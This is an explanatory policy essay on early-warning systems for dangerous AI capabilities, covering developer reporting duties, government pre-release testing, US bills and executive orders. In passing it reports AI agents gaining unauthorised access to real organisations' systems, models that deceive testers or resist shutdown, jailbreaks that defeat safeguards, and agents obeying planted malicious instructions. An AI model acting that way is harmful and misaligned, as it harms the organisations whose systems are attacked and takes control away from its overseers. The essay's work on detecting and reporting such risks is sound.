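# Early-warning systems for dangerous gains in frontier AI capability

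## What an early-warning system for AI has to do

An early-warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) detects when an AI model has gained, or will soon gain, the ability to cause severe harm, and alerts a government official in time to act. Governments have run comparable systems for storms, epidemics and military attacks for decades. Many of the parts exist for AI, including company safety tests, government laboratories and some reporting laws, but they do not yet form one system, and specialists disagree about who should run it.

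### Dangerous capabilities and sudden gains

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies build them. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) sketched an early-warning system for the United States in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, and expected most of the early reports to come from five to ten developers.

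A dangerous capability is an ability, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons, that could cause severe harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. American policy papers often call this a "dual-use capability" because the same skill can also help defenders. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its definition from a 2023 presidential order, which gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

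The clearest recent case is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, tested it and found it a step up from earlier frontier models. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform against a defended one. Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security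 Worries* reports that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic gave early access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix flaws in their own code before such a model became widely available.

*Coordinated Disclosure* describes a hypothetical case in which someone improves an open-source biological design tool, and the new version meaningfully helps anyone designing a pathogen. Such a tool need not be a frontier model, and no company can withdraw it once copies are circulating. An early report would let governments follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures step by step. Developing drugs and vaccines takes far longer than repairing software.

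A sudden gain is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend led observers to expect. UK AISI tracks hacking skill by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* said it was unclear whether a new trend had begun or the models had made a single jump.

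Anthropic wrote of a "striking leap" over its previous model on many benchmarks. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records one of their arguments: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the size of the gain, because harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well defenders prepare.

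### Five stages of a warning

*Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. It adds that a failure in one could make the whole system fail. For AI, it helps to separate the decision to respond from the response itself, because officials can receive a warning, believe it and still not take adequate measures. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003) concluded that this happened in the months before 11 September 2001. That makes five stages: collect, assess, communicate, decide and act.

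Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it on 1 June. The model can break into the control software many water utilities use.

- Collect: the developer's testers run a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, and record several break-ins on a test copy of the software.
- Assess: an analyst confirms that the result is no fluke, that the flaw is still open, and that a person with no hacking skill could get the same result out of the model.
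- Communicate: the developer sends the finding to a named official, who reads it and understands that it is a warning.
- Decide: the official chooses to alert the maker of the control software.
- Act: the maker writes a repair, and the utilities install it before June.

The system fails if any one of its five stages fails. If the testers stop every run after ten minutes, they will miss the break-in, which takes an hour, and the official will never hear about it. The analyst may mistake the result for a glitch and file it away. The finding may sit with the company's lawyers for eight weeks, or go to an agency mailbox that nobody checks. The official may believe it but still want a second test, because the last report of this kind was wrong. Even if everyone acts quickly, the small utilities may have no engineer who can install the repair. In each case, the model goes on sale on 1 June while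 the water systems are still open to attack.

Kraprayoon and colleagues divide this work among "finders", "coordinators" and "defenders". Finders, who include company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers, discover a capability. The coordinator is a clearinghouse that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the defenders, who take countermeasures. Kraprayoon and colleagues found that the weak points in the American arrangements of 2024 were largely in the links between these groups. A bureau of the Commerce Department received the mandatory reports but had neither the task nor the resources of a coordinator, and no agency was clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat.

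### Indicators, thresholds and errors

An indicator is an observable measure that analysts choose because it changes before the event of concern or as it begins. For the water utilities, it might be the share of attempts in which the model breaks into the test system. The alert threshold is the indicator value at which a warning must go out. Analysts set it below the level they judge dangerous. If they judge five break-ins in ten attempts to be dangerous, they might set the threshold at one in ten.

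Lead time, the time between a warning and the moment when action would come too late, is easy to overestimate. Suppose the developer's warning goes out on 1 April, two months before the release, and the repair takes six weeks to write and install. Work has to start by 20 April, so the official has only nineteen days to decide.

An early-warning system can fail by warning of a danger that isn't there (a false alarm) or by giving no warning of one that is (a miss). Lowering the threshold for a warning gives more lead time but causes more false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the analyst's dilemma of whether to alert her principal now or wait until she knows more. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes a former US intelligence officer for whom a warning that comes too late "is not warning, it is entertainment", and notes that audiences learn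 to stop listening when warnings come too early. Davis observes that officials remember earlier warnings that came to nothing and hesitate to pay for defences that may prove unnecessary.

Judging whether a warning succeeded is harder than these definitions suggest. If the utilities install the repair and no attack follows, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. Davis would therefore judge warnings by the damage they help to avoid or limit, and treats accurate prediction as a means to that end. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures.

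### Capability warnings and incident reports

A capability warning is notice, given before harm has occurred, that a model can do something dangerous or soon will be able to. An incident report is notice that an AI system has already caused harm or acted outside its limits. UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview are a capability warning. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is an incident report on Claude models that gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. If the models had tried to get into those systems and failed, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that did not become an incident but easily could have.

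Kraprayoon and colleagues value incident reports but also want capability warnings, since only these can help prevent the gravest incidents before the first one happens. Capability warnings are vague, however. Intelligence analysts distinguish tactical warning, which concerns a specific attack, its target and its timing, from strategic warning, which concerns a change in the general level of danger. A capability warning is mostly strategic. For example, an official might learn that a model could break into a water utility, but not who would use it to do so, which utility they would attack or when.

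One event can yield both. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. The official who led the US cyber-defence agency from 2021 to 2025 recounts the episode in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The news was an incident report for Hugging Face, and it also gave every other company with similar systems evidence of what such agents could do.

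Much current law nevertheless covers only incidents, partly for practical reasons. An incident has a date and usually a victim, so legislators can define it, set a reporting deadline and punish companies that miss it. Whether a model has a dangerous capability is a judgement based on tests, and people dispute the tests. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* called the existing definitions too vague. If a legal duty rests on a vague definition, companies may report everything to escape liability, or withhold reports for fear that the law's protections do not cover them. The United States did have a duty to report on capabilities until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results.

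### Where warning work comes from

The oldest model is the military and intelligence practice of "indications and warning", in which analysts watch for signs that an attack is likely or has begun. Kritz (2024) traces its use of indicators largely to Cynthia Grabo, who served the US Watch Committee, a Cold War warning body, from 1950 to 1975. Grabo wrote a handbook of warning methods, later condensed as *Anticipating Surprise*. Proctor quotes her best-known axiom, that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker".

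Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, explained in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) why the United States was unprepared for the Japanese attack despite having so many warnings. The true signals were mixed in with many incomplete and conflicting reports, which she called noise. Some of those reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made the country less alert, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her argument.

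In disease surveillance, doctors and laboratories routinely report certain illnesses to health authorities, which compare the numbers with those they expect for the season and investigate any excess. This can reveal an outbreak before anyone has identified its cause.

Computer security has a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw privately tells the software's maker or a coordinating body, and the maker gets time to fix it before the details become public. Both 2024 proposals for AI borrow this design, but it only loosely suits AI because a software flaw has one maker who can fix it, while a dangerous capability may require work by utilities, hospitals and ministries that had no part in building the model.

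### The bodies, the views and the questions

Six government bodies recur in the debate.

- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department; until autumn 2026, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- UK AISI does similar work for the British government, on about eight times CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year.
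- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The NSA, the US National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- SIF, the Super Intelligence Force, is a White House task force that coordinates federal policy on AI; President Trump named its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

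Two of these names use the phrase "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). The new wording does not reflect a technical change.

There are four main views on who should detect dangerous capabilities. Kraprayoon and colleagues want Congress to require developers to report them to a government clearinghouse. Others would rely on government testers, who examine models themselves, often before release; CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 such evaluations. The former CISA director, writing in the Oman Observer, calls for a weekly council of company technical leaders and intelligence officials that would piece together weak signals and report to one accountable person in the White House. The Trump administration has preferred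 to leave detection to the developers. In September 2026, the president asked them to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

These views differ on five questions. The first is whether anyone can foresee a dangerous gain, or whether testers discover it only once a finished model has it. The case for a council depends heavily on the answer, because weak signals are worth assembling only if they appear before the gain occurs. The second is whether private firms report promptly and candidly. The more they do so voluntarily, the less a legal duty adds. The third is what current reporting laws cover and what they miss. The fourth is whether warnings lead to action, whoever gives them. The fifth is whether a warning can get from the developer's country to the countries where the harm might occur.

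## The case for requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities

Supporters of a legal reporting duty point out that a developer's staff are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, because they test it during training, before anyone outside the company can use it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. It cites the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not deal with general-purpose models, as an example of regulators being caught off guard.

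The second argument for required reporting is that defenders have more time to prepare if they learn of a dangerous capability before the model is released. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by Joe O'Brien and five co-authors, notes that models that were once the most powerful cost far less to train today, so a capability that one company has now will later be within reach of many. Countermeasures can still arrive in time if attackers do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get a system that has it. Both conditions are most likely to hold while the model is still inside the company.

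O'Brien and colleagues found obstacles to voluntary reporting. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and the government had no clear office to receive their reports. A company that reports voluntarily also takes risks that its silent competitors avoid, and requiring every developer to report removes that disadvantage. Kolt and colleagues add that mandatory reporting of safety tests could discourage companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety. Companies also cannot always judge how serious their own findings are, because the government holds classified information about weapons and attackers that they never see.

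### How the reporting process would work

O'Brien and colleagues developed their design through interviews with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and think tanks. No government has run such a system for AI, so the evidence for it consists of expert judgement and comparisons with other fields.

Most reports would come from developers' own testers. Reports could also come from outside evaluators and from employees who believe their employer is withholding a finding. These employees would need legal protection against retaliation, because many have signed non-disclosure agreements.

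A report would identify the developer and the model and state how sensitive the information is. It would list every dangerous-capability test the developer ran, with the results, and describe the safeguards in place or planned. It would also record how much computing power the training used and where it took place. A full list of tests is more useful than a list of alarming results because it shows analysts what the developer never tested. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors and foreign governments would most like to steal. They want penalties for failing to report and for inaccurate reports. They do not set a deadline, but cite a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack.

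The coordinator, a government clearinghouse, would check that the developer had classified the finding correctly and then rank it. For the ranking, O'Brien and colleagues want an equivalent of the method that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, uses for software flaws. An analyst considers questions such as how much damage the flaw allows, whether an attacker could automate its use and how much the public would suffer. The answers determine which of four instructions applies, from "Track" at the lowest priority to "Act" at the highest. A better-known method scores each flaw's severity from 1 to 10 but doesn't specify a response.

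The coordinator would then send the report to a standing working group for that type of danger. CISA would lead the groups on hacking and on deception and persuasion. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that act on their own, so the coordinator's staff would lead that group. Each group would verify the finding, plan a response and bring in companies or laboratories that could help. A threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the president and the National Security Council.

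In the earlier example, a model that can break into the control software of water utilities is due for release on 1 June. The developer's testers confirm the result on 30 March, and the company files its report on 1 April. The coordinator's analyst notices from the list of tests that nobody tried the model on power station control software, and asks for that test too. She ranks the water finding "Act" because an attacker could automate the break-in and many towns depend on the software.

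On 3 April the report goes to the working group on hacking. CISA's testers reproduce the break-in by 10 April, while the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the water sector, works out which utilities run the software. The software's maker starts work on a fix on 13 April. Writing and installing it takes six weeks, so the utilities are safe by 25 May. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it, and uses the model to search for other flaws in water systems.

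The utilities get the repair a week before the release because the company filed quickly. If the company had filed two weeks later, the repair would have arrived on 8 June, a week after the release. O'Brien and colleagues give the coordinator no power to order the company to postpone the release.

### Where the likeness to software flaws fails

This process is modeled on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, which follows the same order of events and requires secrecy for the same reason. A software patch removes a flaw from every computer on which it is installed, but nobody can patch a capability this way. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use it or withdraw it, but other developers may train a model with the same skill. The water utilities can close the flaws that this model found in April, but a better model will find others in October.

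Defenders therefore have to strengthen whatever the model could be used against. In hacking, the dangerous model can help with this. O'Brien and colleagues imagine agencies and a developer using one to find and repair flaws across several infrastructure sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a similarly capable model and attacks, but achieves very little. In their biology scenario, an AI tool designs dangerous proteins that do not resemble those of any known pathogen and so evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The agencies validate the finding in a laboratory, ask the tool's developer to restrict access, and help the companies improve their screening, but they still have to monitor the tool and others like it.

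Software flaws and dangerous AI capabilities also differ in who can put pressure on a slow company. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually works outside the company that made the software, and can threaten to publish the flaw if the company does nothing. The company that develops a frontier model is usually also the one that finds its dangerous capabilities, and an outsider who published such a finding might only alert attackers to a capability that nobody can remove. This strengthens the case for a legal duty to report, which would supply the pressure that researchers put on software companies.

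### Two other designs

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, propose that companies tell governments considerably more than O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Companies would report current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, data and training methods, which O'Brien and colleagues leave out. Officials who learn that a company is about to train a much larger model would have months more to prepare than if they heard only after it was tested. But a spy who obtained the reports would learn something about how to build the model.

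Kolt and colleagues address this risk by sharing different information with different recipients. Details of development would go only to government bodies that can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain independent. Information on safeguards and findings about risks, including dangerous capabilities and near misses, would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive this material only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to take part even where no law requires it. A company that learns of a rival's finding can then check its own models for the same capability. However, sharing findings this way also means that more people know about a capability before defences are ready, which O'Brien and his co-authors are trying to avoid.

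The third design comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not endanger national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to attack the electricity grid. An incident is any event that weakens a claim. If the developer discovers that someone is using the model for coaching on how to attack a substation, the claim has failed and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government.

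The responsible agency would have more power than O'Brien's coordinator. It could organise an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Apollo Research's own summary, *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), gives the example of a person who gets round a model's safeguards to work on a bioweapon. The agency then requires developers to improve the filters that catch such attempts.

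Ortega defends the design by comparing it with nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where American rules already require reports of events that harmed nobody. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator had to notify its regulator because a back-up containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. The 24-hour deadline also has precedents, since nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that an organism has escaped containment.

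However, this regime starts late for an early-warning system because it covers models that the public can already use. Ortega mentions models used only inside a company as a possible extension. The regime is better suited to catching what tests before release have missed. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University similarly calls testing before release important but insufficient and asks for reports of adverse events as well.

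### The federal duty that lapsed and the two bills of 2026

The United States had a reporting duty for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. According to Kolt and colleagues, developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A threshold like this is useful because a company can work out before training whether it applies. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested looking for thresholds based on capability.

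The order's legal basis was weak. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that a complex reporting duty with no end date might not stand up in court. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. The bureau had not issued the final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A duty created by Congress would have been harder to remove, and two bills now before the House of Representatives would create one.

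Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first in June 2026. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had no "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers capability warnings as well as incidents. A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The same deadline would apply if a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research in ways that might have serious implications for national security or public safety. The developer would also have to report near misses, in which only luck or someone else's action prevented a serious incident. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a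 violation.

The bill's capability triggers do not depend on release, so they would apply to an unreleased model as long as the Secretary's rules covered it. No clause deals specifically with models that a company uses only internally. The trigger for bad behaviour, such as deceiving testers or resisting shutdown, is narrower. It exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production use and the result does not suggest that the model would behave the same way in production.

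The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set a shorter deadline for a different set of events. Developers would have 72 hours to report theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of these four triggers require no harm and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days.

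None of the four is the discovery of a dangerous capability, so under this bill the developer in the water example would not have to file a 72-hour report on its test results. The finding could reach the government through a safety report that the developer must publish by the day of release, which leaves no time for a six-week repair. Moran's bill would require a report by 6 April. If the agencies then worked at the same pace as before, the repair would start on 18 April and finish two days before the release.

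The FRONTIER Act is much more explicit about internal use. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They would also have to publish how they decide whether to use a risky model internally. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire licensed outside assessors to examine both internal use and public release and report at least every six months. These provisions would give officials regular information about models the public never sees, though a quarterly summary is too slow to warn of a sudden gain in capability.

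Both bills were at an early stage when last recorded. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. In July, LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), showed no co-sponsors and no further progress. The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to the same committee and to the science committee on 23 July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

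### Cost, leaks and vague triggers

The public cost of a clearinghouse looks modest. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year on a budget of about $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. That budget is still not much less than the $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's entire AI testing centre. The estimate also leaves out what developers would spend preparing reports and what agencies and utilities would spend responding to them. It would be far too low if companies reported everything to protect themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American hotline for child-abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

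Companies worry more about leaks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the coordinator should collect only what it needs to rank a finding, shield trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and apply the government's existing rules for sensitive material. These measures protect details of how a model was built better than they protect the finding itself. A list of which models can attack which unrepaired systems would be valuable to a hostile state even if it contained nothing about training methods. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the coordinator would need extremely strong security, but their budget does not give a separate figure for it.

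Vague triggers are harder to fix. The trigger in Moran's bill is whether a capability "could materially enable or accelerate" an attack, and two careful companies could read those words differently. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the government's standards institute work out common definitions with developers and security researchers, specifying the scale of harm to the order of magnitude. Otherwise one company might call a danger "high" if it expected ten deaths, and another only if it expected a thousand. But several of the experts O'Brien's team interviewed feared that clear thresholds would lead officials to respond to large jumps and miss a danger that built up in small steps. They wanted continuous monitoring in the long run, which would require more staff and more intrusion into companies.

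Ortega proposes that each company commit to specific claims in advance, which would avoid some of the argument. He concedes that this rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency insist on broad claims, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But "unacceptable" is no easier to define than "materially".

A duty that depends on what a developer knows also gives the developer a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Under Moran's bill, the seven days begin when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has something to report, and a company that never tests its model on water systems may never reach that point. The full list of tests in O'Brien's design would expose some of these gaps, but only after a company had filed a report. To address the remaining gaps, O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to fund government testers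 who can examine the models, so that officials do not depend wholly on what companies choose to find out.

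## The case for governments testing models themselves

A government that relies on company reports can miss dangers that the companies didn't test for. If a developer never tests its model on power station control software, even an honest report won't cover that risk. Government testers can choose their own targets and use classified information that companies never see. They can also run the same tests on every developer's models. Each company designs its own tests, so officials who have only company reports can't easily tell which of two models is more dangerous.

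Outside firms that test models for developers remove only some of these weaknesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest and a "lopsided power dynamic" between these firms and the companies they assess. The Associated Press notes that a developer can limit an outside firm's access or stop using the firm. In car safety, by contrast, government staff crash the cars themselves, publish the data and set national standards. The American car regulator buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers cannot withhold them. A government can likewise download a model that its developer has published, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

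The case for government testing is strongest for models that no company report will cover. The US government has little power to make a Chinese developer report to it. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, other people can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and they will not file reports either. Unless an intelligence agency learns of the danger some other way, a government has to test such models to find out what they can do.

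### From access agreement to briefing

The American government's testing centre and UK AISI both depend on developers' consent to test unreleased models. In 2024 the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and other frontier companies had not signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISI, announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down.

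The developer then supplies the model, usually by letting testers send requests to a copy on its own servers so that it doesn't have to share the weights. A model that is ready for sale refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it to attack a network may learn only that it refuses. Testers therefore need a copy with the safeguards reduced or removed to measure what the model can do, as well as the version the public will get to find out whether the safeguards hold.

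The British and American institutes first tested a model jointly in 2024, before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff asked the model sets of questions, gave it tools and had it attempt multi-step tasks, and asked specialists to probe it by hand. They compared the results with those of earlier models. The American testers defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic before the release and published them about four weeks after it.

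More recent tests, such as UK AISI's simulated network attack, are longer and harder to mark. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result and still make a serious mistake on the way, which testers will see only if they examine every step. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

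The developer usually gets the findings first, because it can add safeguards or postpone the release. Government officials need a shorter account that states which version the testers used and what they did not test. In the water example, testers might tell officials that a copy without safeguards broke into the control software in four runs out of ten, that the version for sale did so in one run out of fifty, and that nobody tested attacks on power stations. An official who learned only the second figure would underestimate the danger, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and a user could bypass them with the right prompt.

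### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the security agencies the leading role in testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. CAISI's parent institute has only a consulting role.

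The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

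The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could also miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the warning time before public release depends on how long the partners have it to themselves. The order sets no minimum for that period. If the partners get the water-system model on 1 May and the public gets it on 1 June, the government can start testing on 1 April. If the agencies then need twelve days to confirm the break-in and alert the software's maker, as in the earlier example, the six-week repair is ready on 25 May. If the partners get the model only a week before the public, testing starts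 on 25 April and the repair is ready on 18 June, more than two weeks after the public release.

It also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives or guidance to widen access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A water company could then use such a model to search its systems for flaws, if it had someone who could run the search and fix the flaws it found.

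### The secret framework and Gold Eagle

A White House official told CBS News that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House has not published it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified but the benchmarks and thresholds are secret by law, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people who said that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the draft was only an outline. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

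Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies on 1 September for the text, the participants' names and the legal basis. New frontier models were already going through the review, according to the group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). A White House spokesperson replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

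It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the NSA most. But that doesn't explain why the terms of participation are also secret. Unless the terms are published, outsiders can't tell which companies take part, how much of the 30 days testers actually get, or whether anyone must act on a finding.

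Secrecy also affects who gets early access. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that developers should not decide this alone, because no company knows all the equipment that power, telephone and banking networks use. Whole sectors could miss the chance to repair their systems. They want public rules on who is eligible and how to apply. Comcast would benefit from such access, but its staff are right that an operator can't apply under rules it hasn't seen.

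The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury had to set up by 2 July. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. It exists because AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort the reports. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. If a report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case on the agency's existing platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating disclosure, announced that a replacement platform would open on 17 September and that all reports to CISA would have to go through it after 17 November.

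Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything. When it started, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury had not requested specific funding for it in the 2027 budget, and the legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had oversold Gold Eagle, though it could help organisations decide which repairs to make first.

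Despite its name, Gold Eagle differs from the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. It deals with flaws in software, while theirs would receive warnings about what models can do. In the water example, Gold Eagle could handle a report of a flaw in the control software, but its published task doesn't cover the more general warning that a new model can find such flaws, or that other models soon will.

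### Foreign and open-weight models

A government can test an open-weight model by downloading it and running it on its own machines. It needs no agreement with the developer, who cannot watch the tests. CAISI did this for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their work.

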